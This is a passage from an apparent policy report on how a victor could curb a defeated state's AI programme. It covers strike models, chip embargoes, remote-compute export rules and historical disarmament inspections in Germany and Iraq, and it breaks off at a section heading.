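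The strikes did not deter investors in the Gulf, at least not at first. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), though insurance has become much more expensive and Iran has renewed its threats. The Emirates are considering spreading their largest planned campus across the country and putting parts of it underground. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, attributes the survival of the Gulf's plans to state funds that invest for the long term, cheap energy, and a location close to customers in South Asia and East Africa. He adds that air defences stopped about 95 per cent of the drones and 93 per cent of the ballistic missiles that Iran launched up to 6 May.

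A defeated state is likely to have none of these advantages. Its treasury will be empty, and the victor may well have destroyed its air defences before anything else. The Gulf shows how a rich country can keep building under attack, so Iran is a better guide to what a poor and isolated one can do.

### How long bombing could delay a great power

In 2026 a researcher published a quantitative model of what would happen if the United States and China attacked each other's AI hardware. It was meant to test Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The model is not about defeated states, but it is the most detailed attempt to work out how much damage bombing can do to an AI programme.

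The model starts with the amount of effective compute a country would need to train an AI system of a given ability, up to superintelligence. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so halving the FLOP needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The modeller then takes a forecast of the world's AI compute and estimates each country's share and how it is divided among data centres. The modeller puts China's share at about 14 per cent, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, assuming the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access.

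The modeller then accounts for software progress. Researchers use compute to run experiments, and increasingly to run AI systems that do research themselves, so in the model a country with less compute also improves its algorithms more slowly. Finally, the modeller removes some of the compute and reruns the whole calculation. The delay is the difference between the two dates on which the country reaches the target.

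The attacks come in three sizes:

- **Minimal strikes** hit either the largest data centres or the factories that make the chips. Destroying as much as 90 per cent of a country's existing compute causes surprisingly little delay, because each year's new chips outnumber all the older ones. Destroying the factories does nearly ten times as much, but only if the attacker does it early. Once the defender has installed the chips it needs, the factories no longer matter.
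- **Medium strikes** hit both. They do not produce a much longer delay than an early attack on the factories, but they stay useful for longer, since a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.
- **Maximal strikes** begin in the same way and then continue, with the attacker destroying 90 per cent of the new compute every month. These work much better than the others.

In every modelled scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived delayed it by at most three years. Earlier attacks can delay it longer, and the modeller suggests thinking of bombing in general as a delay of one to five years.

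The defender can also offset much of the damage by pooling its surviving chips. A country's chips normally belong to many companies, which use a large share of them to serve customers, but after an attack the government can seize those that remain. In the model, it gives 90 per cent of the surviving compute to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

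Destroying part of a country's compute could speed up its leading AI project if the government then pooled what was left. Suppose the leading company had a quarter of the country's compute and spent 63 per cent of that on research, so that about 16 per cent of the national total went into its AI development. If an attacker destroyed half of the total and the government gave 90 per cent of the rest to the company's AI development, the project would have 45 per cent of the old total, almost three times what it had before. If the attacker destroyed 90 per cent, the project would still have 9 per cent of the old total, a cut of a little over two-fifths.

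These results come from a model of a kind of war that nobody has fought. They depend on uncertain forecasts, especially the forecast that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI, and the model covers only attacks on hardware. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises similar doubts without a model. It questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress in AI, and whether governments could agree on, or even observe, the line that a project must not cross.

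### When the replacements do not arrive

The short delays depend heavily on the assumption that the country under attack keeps building at full speed, whatever the cost. The modeller admits that private investors would probably be reluctant to fund data centres that an enemy might bomb, and leaves open whether the government would step in. The assumption could hold for the United States or China, but it may be badly wrong for a state that has just lost a war.

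The effect is easy to work out. Suppose a state has a stock of chips equal to 1, and that new deliveries would normally make the stock grow 2.5-fold every year. The attacker destroys 90 per cent of it in one night. After that:

stock after t years = 0.1 + share of normal deliveries received × (2.5^t − 1)

If the state still receives all its normal deliveries, its stock returns to 1 when 2.5^t reaches 1.9, after about eight months. If it receives only a tenth of them, 2.5^t has to reach 10, which takes about two and a half years.

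| Years after the strike | No strike | Strike, full deliveries | Strike, a tenth of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 1.6 |

Three years after the strike, the state is less than a month behind where it would have been if it receives full deliveries, but with a tenth of deliveries it stays two and a half years behind for as long as the restriction lasts. The pattern is similar at other growth rates. If the stock normally tripled every year, recovery would take about seven months with full deliveries and 2.1 years with a tenth. If it only doubled, recovery would take about 11 months and 3.3 years.

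Even in the last column, the state's deliveries grow each year, because they are set at a tenth of a growing flow. If the victor instead held deliveries at a tenth of the first year's level, 0.15 a year, the state would need six years to get back to 1. With no deliveries, it would stay at 0.1 and then shrink as chips failed.

Before the war, Iran expected to go from about 10 petaflops to between 300 and 400 in 2026. Had those chips been arriving steadily, they would have made up for the loss of all its existing capacity in under two weeks. The bombing of Sharif set Iran back because replacements did not arrive, which had more to do with money, sanctions and the blockade than with the bomb. Bombing therefore achieves little unless the victor can also reliably keep new chips out, which depends on controlling trade.

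The other ways of recovering look weak for a state like Iran too. Iran had little left to pool after the strike. By late 2025 its government was already saying that every AI project in the country was connected to the national platform. Pooling made sense for a country with so few chips, but it also put them in one place. A single bomb was enough to shut down Iran's most important site, whereas an attacker would have to find and hit dozens of sites in a great power.

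Repeated strikes are also a more realistic option against a defeated state. Between nuclear powers, a bombing campaign lasting months would be extremely risky. A victor that controls the airspace of a country without nuclear weapons might be able to keep bombing for years at modest cost, so the most effective scenario in the model could be the cheapest in this case. The victor would still have to find each new data centre, and would in effect be continuing the war.

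Bombing also leaves the state free to use better training methods. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after about two years a state left with a tenth of its chips could train a model as good as any it could have trained before the bombing. It wouldn't need to invent the methods itself if researchers elsewhere kept publishing them. It would still fall behind the leading countries, which would have both the new methods and new chips. But a victor afraid of one particular ability, such as guiding drones or helping to design a pathogen, would care about the absolute level of capability, and the state could get closer to that ability every year using the chips that survived.

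### Osirak and the question of resolve

Bombing may also make the victim want the technology more. Both sides of this argument cite Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, which France had built for Iraq outside Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had begun to operate. Israel's government said that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. Ten years later, after the Gulf War, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the attack for making the Americans' job easier.

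Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had backfired. Until then, in her account, Iraq's nuclear scientists had neither a clear order to build a bomb nor the resources for it, and the attack led Saddam to give them both. He began a secret programme to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route than plutonium, but one that did not depend on a French reactor with French technicians and international inspectors around it. Within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon.

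Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam already wanted the bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that by the late 1970s he was describing nuclear weapons as a shield that would let Arab armies fight a conventional war against Israel. Defenders can also point out that France never rebuilt the reactor and that Iraq still had no bomb when the coalition attacked in 1991.

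These accounts can be reconciled, because a dictator can want a weapon for years and start paying for it only after he is humiliated. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor, or whether the inspectors would have caught it trying to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer seems right that the attack changed Iraq's priorities, which would have sped up the weapons programme, but it also took away Iraq's easiest route to a weapon, which would have slowed it.

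Iran's reaction in the first days after the Sharif strike resembled the start of the Iraqi case. The first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that Iran's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs", as Hearst reported. Tajrishi said that people who had opposed government policies were now defending the university, that he had not seen such unity in his 32 years there, and that experts abroad had offered to help rebuild at their own expense. He wanted Iran to supply AI services to other countries.

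By the autumn he was complaining that the money had not arrived. Iraq could respond to the Osirak strike because in the 1980s it had oil revenue, foreign credit and suppliers willing to sell to it. Iran had far less of all three, and much else to repair. Resolve may matter less for a state that cannot pay or import, though eight months is a short time to judge by. Iraq's programme also took years to produce anything, and outsiders missed most of it until after the 1991 war. If Iran's leaders have drawn the same lesson from Sharif as Saddam drew from Osirak, they will put their next chips somewhere less conspicuous than a university campus.

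## Cutting off chips, equipment and help from abroad

Iran needs foreign chips to replace the ones it lost at Sharif, and almost any other defeated state would be in the same position, because no country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those designs. It prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Each AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory in large amounts.

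A victor with those governments on its side could stop supply at several points. It could block the chips, or the memory they need to be of much use for AI. If the state tried to build its own chip factory, the victor could ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling it machines or sending engineers to service them.

The exceptions are the few states that control part of the chip supply chain. If South Korea lost a war, a victor that dismantled its memory factories would also cut off its own supply of memory chips.

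### The chips a state already owns

An embargo leaves a state with its existing chips, which wear out slowly. Meta counted the faults that interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model, released in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, it traced 148 interruptions to faulty processors and 72 to their memory. At that rate about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault each year. Some of those faults were probably temporary, so fewer chips would have died for good, though failures may become more common with age. If 9 per cent of the remaining chips did die every year, then:

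share of chips still working after t years = 0.91^t

Three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years and about half after seven. Engineers could repair some servers with parts from dead ones. An embargo on spare parts would reduce usable computing capacity faster, because one broken network switch can leave many working chips idle.

Better methods would more than make up for the losses, as they could after bombing. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. At that rate it would fall 23-fold in three years, so a state that had lost a quarter of its chips by then could still train a model that would once have needed 17 times its original stock. But if the leading countries' stocks grew 2.5-fold a year, the state's stock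 relative to theirs would fall over the same period to about a twentieth of what it had been.

### Iraq's imports after 1991

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept the ban after the 1991 ceasefire. Medicine was exempt, and a committee of Council members could allow food and other humanitarian goods. For the first six years, each exporting government largely decided what was suitable to send. In 1996 the Council set up a system to monitor dual-use goods. Iraq and the exporting country both had to notify the UN of any item on a long list, so inspectors could compare the two reports and then check how Iraq was using the item.

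The oil-for-food programme began at the end of that year. It let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on humanitarian goods, but committee members could put contracts on hold. They often objected that the goods might have a military use, or that the seller had left out technical details. According to UN News' *Iraq*, in one week in May, around 2001, the committee released contracts worth $42 million and held others worth $238 million, including diesel locomotives and a $147 million contract for the electricity sector. The total on hold reached $3.7 billion.

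In May 2002 the Council replaced this system with a Goods Review List, which ran to 300 pages, according to *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. Military goods remained banned, and dual-use goods on the list needed a review. Everything else needed only a check by UN officials.

**Computers on the list.** The UN Security Council's *Goods review list* (2002) required a review of any computer that could perform more than 28,000 million theoretical operations a second, or Mtops. The drafters adjusted for the length of the numbers a computer handled, much as American chip rules do today:

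rating = operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half. In January 2002 the United States had raised its threshold for sales to countries such as China and India to 190,000 Mtops, nearly seven times Iraq's limit.

In 2002 someone could have exceeded 28,000 Mtops by wiring together about half a dozen of the best desktop computers into a cluster. The conventional weapons part of the list did not add up the speeds of machines joined by an ordinary local network, but the nuclear part expressly covered clusters built with off-the-shelf networking equipment. It exempted computers built into medical equipment, though exporters still had to report the fast ones to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

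Other entries covered most of what a state would need for its own AI programme, including fast links between computers, powerful graphics processors, chip design software, and machines for printing circuits with features of half a micrometre or less. One entry was for "neural computers", a term export controllers used for hardware built to imitate networks of neurons. The list is probably the closest any victor has come to restricting a defeated state's AI hardware, but it was used to review imports and did not limit what Iraq could own.

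A fixed threshold like this one goes out of date quickly. An H100 would rate at least a thousand times above the 2002 limit, and many gaming computers and ordinary laptops would exceed it too. The Council could amend the list. The United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002) records that it changed the biological, chemical and missile parts in December 2002, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The American-led invasion came three months later, so nobody found out whether the Council could have kept the limit up to date as computers got faster.

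### What got through

Iraq bought many banned goods despite the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched for weapons after the invasion. Its *Supplying Iraq With Prohibited Commodities* lists companies in Jordan, India, France, Italy, Romania and Turkey that seem to have sold Iraq goods possibly related to weapons of mass destruction. The governments of Syria, Belarus, North Korea, Yugoslavia and Yemen backed sales of conventional arms. The number of suppliers grew sharply between 1995 and 2003, and the group's *Procurement Suppliers in the Transition and Miscalculation Phases, 1998 to 2003* lists eight new partners in the last five years of that period.

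The money came from trade deals with neighbours, surcharges on oil, kickbacks on approved contracts, and smuggling. Democracy Now! (2005) reported that an independent inquiry had found that Saddam Hussein's government collected $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges from more than 2,000 companies. At 2025 prices, that would buy more than 50,000 H100 chips, or more than 25,000 if smugglers doubled the price.

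The American plan that led to the Goods Review List aimed to ease civilian imports and cut off Iraq's illicit oil trade. Iraq's neighbours did not want to lose that trade. Governments in the region refused the second part of the plan, and the Council adopted only the first, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Later investigations asked why members of the sanctions committee, including the United States, had let Iraq sell oil outside the programme for ten years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) notes. Part of the answer is that Jordan and Turkey, which were buying the oil, were American allies.

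Yet the embargo on Iraq achieved much of its purpose. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had never rebuilt the banned weapons programmes it had essentially lost in 1991, although Saddam hoped to. Weapons inspections also contributed, and their effect is hard to separate from the embargo's.

The same amount of leakage would do more harm with AI chips than with enrichment equipment. A uranium enrichment plant needs thousands of matching parts and people who can make them work together, so an embargo that stops most of the parts can stop the plant. A server full of chips is a finished product that works once plugged in, so if an embargo stops nine servers in ten, the tenth still runs. Ten servers would weigh a little over a tonne and hold about 80 H100s, which is roughly what the strict ceiling worked out earlier allowed a whole country.

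### The cost to Iraqi civilians

The embargo contributed to a collapse in Iraqi living conditions, though how much is uncertain. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports that real GDP per head had already fallen by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran. It also cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis which found that health funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. Medicines ran short, children went hungry, and dirty water spread disease.

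Estimates of how many children died in Iraq differ widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* quotes two. Blacker and colleagues attributed 380,000 to 480,000 deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1998 to the war and the sanctions. Mason and colleagues estimated at most 68,000 excess deaths between 1991 and 1996. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of research on many countries, warns that governments under sanctions may manipulate surveys to exaggerate the harm. In Iraq's case, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had rigged an influential 1999 survey. They found that later surveys showed no major rise in child deaths after 1990. The lower figures now look more credible, but at the time the belief that sanctions had killed half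 a million children did a lot to weaken support for the sanctions.

An embargo on AI chips alone would do far less harm than the sanctions on Iraq. Iraq's deepest losses came from the ban on selling oil, which took away the money for food, medicine and repairs. A state that could still export, and could import everything except chips, would lose mainly the civilian benefits of AI. But the committee's holds on locomotives and electrical equipment show how an embargo on military goods tends to spread to civilian ones. A chip embargo could spread in the same way, because data centres need transformers, cooling systems and generators that hospitals also use.

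### Kazan, Lipetsk and rented computers

A state can also do forbidden work in another country, out of reach of the victor's inspectors. In the 1920s the German army evaded the Versailles ban on tanks and military aircraft through a secret arrangement with the Soviet Union, which was also isolated and wanted German technology and training. From 1925, German pilots trained and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, flying mostly Dutch fighters. Near Kazan, German officers tested prototype tanks that German firms had built and labelled as tractors.

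The schools trained only a few dozen German tank officers and a few hundred airmen before Hitler's government closed them in 1933, but they gave Germany instructors and test results that it could use when it began to rearm openly. The Manchester Guardian revealed part of the military cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926, but this did not stop the schools, and the Allies still withdrew their inspectors from Germany the next month.

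The equivalent for AI is to rent computing power abroad, which is easier to arrange than a tank school. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers of Nvidia chips there, and they planned to train a model and take it home. A state with good internet connections could send the data online instead.

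The Allies could not close the site at Kazan in the 1920s because the Soviet Union owned the land. The victor has more leverage over a foreign data centre, which usually depends on chips that its owner bought from an American company. American export rules mostly covered the sale of chips, not rented access, until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

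A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries, which include Iraq, 23 years after the fall of Saddam Hussein, as well as Iran and North Korea.

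The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs permission to start using its existing chips for restricted customers, even through a middleman, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. The government requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which made a deal in 2025 to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

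A victor could copy this arrangement because it works through suppliers and hosts, so nobody has to enter the defeated state. But the threshold would have to be much lower. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s could do about 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1. A company could apparently also rent just under the limit in each of several unlinked data centres. The rule depends on hosts knowing who their customers really are, and it would do little against a host whose chips did not depend on American technology.

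### What denial has done to China

China is the best-measured case of a country that cannot freely buy AI chips. It is an undefeated rival with an enormous economy, so it shows what an embargo can do against an especially hard target.

American policy has been unsteady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption against licensing exports to China of chips such as the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The bureau would now judge each application on its merits. Approval requires that an American laboratory test the chips, that the buyer screen remote users, and that the seller ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, a cap that rises with American sales. Ten months later the same government tightened the rules on rented compute.

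Smuggling is harder to measure. Other researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million of its slower H20 chips there in 2024, which together would have about the processing power of 150,000 H100s. If both estimates are roughly right, smuggling gave China about as much processing power as legal H20 sales did.

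A defeated state would find it harder to smuggle on that scale because it would have less money and fewer companies to conceal the trade. But if it smuggled in a thousandth of the middle estimate for China, it would have 140 chips, well above the 80 allowed under the strict ceiling. Other governments are not well placed to stop this smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This suggests that nobody had been tracking those figures.

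**China's own chips.** China also makes AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. ASML cannot sell China extreme ultraviolet machines, so the country's main chipmaker, SMIC, prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, each is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 600,000 would match roughly 480,000 H100s, a little less than the number of chips that the Emirates alone had agreed to import each year.

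The chip gap has not produced an equally large gap in models. In May 2025 China had about a fifth as much AI cluster performance as the United States. If compute were all that mattered, and efficiency doubled every eight months, better methods would take about 19 months to cancel a fivefold disadvantage. But DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. Egan points out that following others is cheaper than going first, and many people believe that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's work, perhaps by training on o1's outputs. A defeated state with access to other countries' models could catch up in the same way, using far fewer chips than the leader had.

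Supporters of controls argue that training advanced models without enough advanced chips will get harder as training runs grow. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. Having fewer chips also limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developers can run.

Critics reply that controls push the target to build what it can no longer buy. Egan, who supports controls on China, still warns that its investment could create a supply chain beyond American control. The Chinese state has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through its main fund, but it set up that fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. The controls probably did less to create China's ambition to make its own chips than to supply Huawei with customers who would otherwise have bought from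 Nvidia. Both arguments can be true, because controls can slow a country for some years and a rich enough country can use those years to build a replacement.

### CoCom

The longest test of such restrictions was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had 17 members and was not based on a treaty. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that it broadly worked, although officials complained throughout that it did not. Only the United States tried to control what buyers did with its goods after the first sale, as its new rule on data centres does for chips.

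The Soviet Union smuggled mainframes and whole production lines through third countries. In the worst scandal, in the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Norway's trade ministry had listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry had registered it as an older model that export controls did not cover. The suppliers also sent people to update the software.

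The Soviet Union often wasted the foreign technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee bidding against one another for the same IBM computer. From the late 1960s, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's designs, which kept their industry behind IBM.

Galeev and Sastry doubt that such controls would work as well against China. China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, which the chip industry needs, and it has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC. It also sells worldwide, whereas Soviet computers rarely left the Eastern bloc.

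Most defeated states would be much more like the Soviet Union, but with smaller economies. Few could build a chip industry under an embargo, so the risk that controls speed up self-sufficiency applies mainly to great powers. A defeated state would look for another supplier. In CoCom's time, almost all good computers came from countries in or close to the alliance. China now makes its own AI chips, and although it needs nearly all of them at home, it could spare 80 or even 8,000 if it wanted to help an enemy of the United States. Iraq's neighbours kept trading with it despite sanctions because they wanted cheap oil. A victor that wanted a lasting embargo on AI chips would have to persuade Beijing to join or search every ship and lorry entering the defeated state.

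## Inspecting declared sites and finding hidden ones

An embargo leaves a state with the chips it already owns, and the state will probably smuggle in a few more. A victor that wants to limit their use has to find out where they are and what the state is using them for. Allied officers did this for weapons in Germany after the First World War, and United Nations inspectors did it in Iraq after 1991. Both groups destroyed large quantities of arms that the defeated state had declared or could not easily hide. They were much worse at finding the arms it concealed, and in Iraq the inspectors spent years searching for weapons that no longer existed.

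### The control commission in Germany

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which supervised the disarmament of the German army, worked from Berlin under a French general. The Treaty of Versailles allowed its members to go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable, and the Germans had no right to refuse them. Tanner puts its strength at about 400 officers and another 1,000 staff, though his chart shows only 291 officers. The first visits, in September 1919, were trial runs that the German government had asked for, hoping to finish disarmament quickly. By early 1927 the commission had made 33,381 inspections. Politics interrupted the work for long periods, so the inspections took place in about 40 months, at more than 800 a month.

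Germany paid for all of this, spending over 38 million gold marks by 1924. German authorities also destroyed the weapons and aircraft themselves, and Allied officers checked that they had done it. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to the New York Times.

The commission could not tell from these figures how much was left, because it never had a reliable starting inventory. By the time the treaty came into force, the German army had demobilised and had disposed of weapons or passed them on without Allied officers watching. The two sides argued for years about how many the army had destroyed. The treaty also did not define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

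Many Germans blamed the commission for factory closures and lost jobs, and few wanted to help it. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. In the autumn of 1924, crowds in two Bavarian towns stoned Allied officers' cars. The commission made up for some of this by paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they exposed, to a maximum of 10,000 marks, with money the German government had to advance. It claimed that 20 million denunciations had given it almost perfect information. That number is hard to believe in a country of some 60 million people, and the commission still missed a good deal.

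Its officers also moved into the most important arms factories. Germany objected that a right to visit "as often as" they liked did not include a right to stay, but Marshal Foch overruled it, and eight officers settled in Essen, home of the Krupp arms works. The inspectors' own governments slowed them down more than Germany's objection did. France held four of the commission's nine votes, and Britain came to think the French were using inspections to keep Germany weak. In 1923 the Allies began requiring unanimous decisions, which gave Britain a veto, and the work slowed considerably.

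After a long break caused by the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the Allies held a general inspection to decide whether Germany had finished disarming. It took five months and more than 2,000 visits, and it found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The Allies considered the other 5 per cent serious enough to delay their departure from part of the Rhineland. Germany still had a general staff, which the treaty had abolished. It was also training irregular forces and had not converted all its arms factories to civilian work.

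A percentage of cases is a poor measure of danger, since a general staff that plans rearmament matters more than a shed of undeclared rifles. It also left out Germany's activities abroad. The inspectors could go anywhere in Germany but had no right to visit the tank school at Kazan.

Tanner doubts that Germany's illegal training in the 1920s made much difference to its army in the late 1930s. He takes the secret research and testing more seriously because they kept German arms firms from falling behind. The commission was less effective at detecting what engineers were learning than at counting guns.

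### What UN inspectors found in Iraq

In April 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. No international body had inspected chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles on site before, and UNSCOM started with about a dozen people at headquarters. Under an agreement Iraq accepted that May, inspectors could enter any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could also copy records, interview officials, photograph sites from the air and take samples out of the country, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the UN body that replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999.

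The plan relied on Iraq to declare honestly, within 15 days, what it owned. Inspectors would then check the list, supervise the destruction and keep monitoring the factories. Many people expected the work to take about a year, but UNSCOM stayed until December 1998. Iraq was supposed to pay for the inspections, as Germany had, but it refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms, so the inspectors were funded by frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments.

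UNSCOM did very well, judged by what it destroyed. By March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 38,537 chemical munitions, some of them empty, according to UNSCOM (1998). It had also destroyed all of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

Iraq's first list left out a great deal. It declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept 85, according to figures from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept back missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions, and said it had destroyed them all. Destroying them without international supervision broke the ceasefire terms and left inspectors unable to confirm the numbers.

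UNSCOM missed so much partly because it was set up to check Iraq's declarations, which were false for four years. Iraq also obstructed visits. In 1991 its men fired shots to stop a nuclear team from photographing lorries, and later held another team in a car park for four days. UNSCOM also made choices that look worse in hindsight. It put most of its effort into missiles and chemical weapons, where it could show results, and little into biological weapons, where it had only suspicions. Most inspectors were on loan from governments and took part in only one or two missions, so newcomers spent much of their time learning what their predecessors had known.

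The technology of the time also limited inspectors. In 1991, laboratories were poor at analysing biological samples that contained disinfectant. Years later, scientists retested samples from that period and found the strain of anthrax that Iraq had used in its weapons.

The breakthrough came partly because Hussein Kamel, who was Saddam's son-in-law and had run Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then took UNSCOM's chairman to Kamel's chicken farm, which held a large store of weapons documents, and admitted that it had been hiding things. UNSCOM also deserves some credit, because it had reported its suspicions about a biological programme eight months before Kamel left.

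The inspectors' investigation of VX, a nerve agent, was more methodical. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of something much larger, and the next year Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, as UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) recounts. The inspectors uncovered this by combining several kinds of evidence. Purchase records showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients, and foreign suppliers confirmed the purchases. Interviews with Iraqi scientists exposed gaps in the official account. The inspectors found chemical traces on the production equipment only in 1997, after they had worked out which plant to test.

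### Cameras, tags and missing weapons

After Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in late 1993, UNSCOM stationed permanent teams in Baghdad, tagged missile parts and installed cameras at factories that could serve both civilian and military purposes. Sunlight washed out the picture at certain hours, dust covered the lenses, and power cuts at night left the room dark. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the last chapter of the same history, adds that when inspectors pointed a camera at a particular machine, the Iraqis often stopped using that machine. The cameras worked better at missile sites than at biological ones.

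Monitoring may have been more useful as a deterrent. Iraq pursued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 and stopped them once the monitoring system was running. It resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Kamel and other senior Iraqis said that inspections had held them back. UNMOVIC had an incentive to believe this, since it was judging its own work and its predecessor's. Iraq apparently never resumed making chemical weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group attributed this to Saddam's desire to have sanctions lifted. The two motives reinforced each other, because the Security Council had tied the end of sanctions to disarmament.

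The inspectors' remaining doubts about Iraq's weapons did more damage than anything they had missed. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, listed the main items whose fate inspectors could not verify before the 2003 war, including about 50 missile warheads, some 650 filled chemical munitions and 1.6 tonnes of VX. UNMOVIC's teams went back to Iraq in November 2002 and made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

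The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from a small number of old and abandoned munitions. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) reported that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that the biological stockpile was gone too. Iraq's statements about its stockpiles had therefore been close to the truth for years, and UNMOVIC now thinks that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. Few people believed Iraq, because it had lied so thoroughly before and had destroyed much of the evidence. Governments assumed that weapons listed as "unaccounted for" still existed. UNMOVIC says that proving it had nothing left was by then "in many cases" a "mission impossible" for Iraq.

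### Three jobs for AI inspectors

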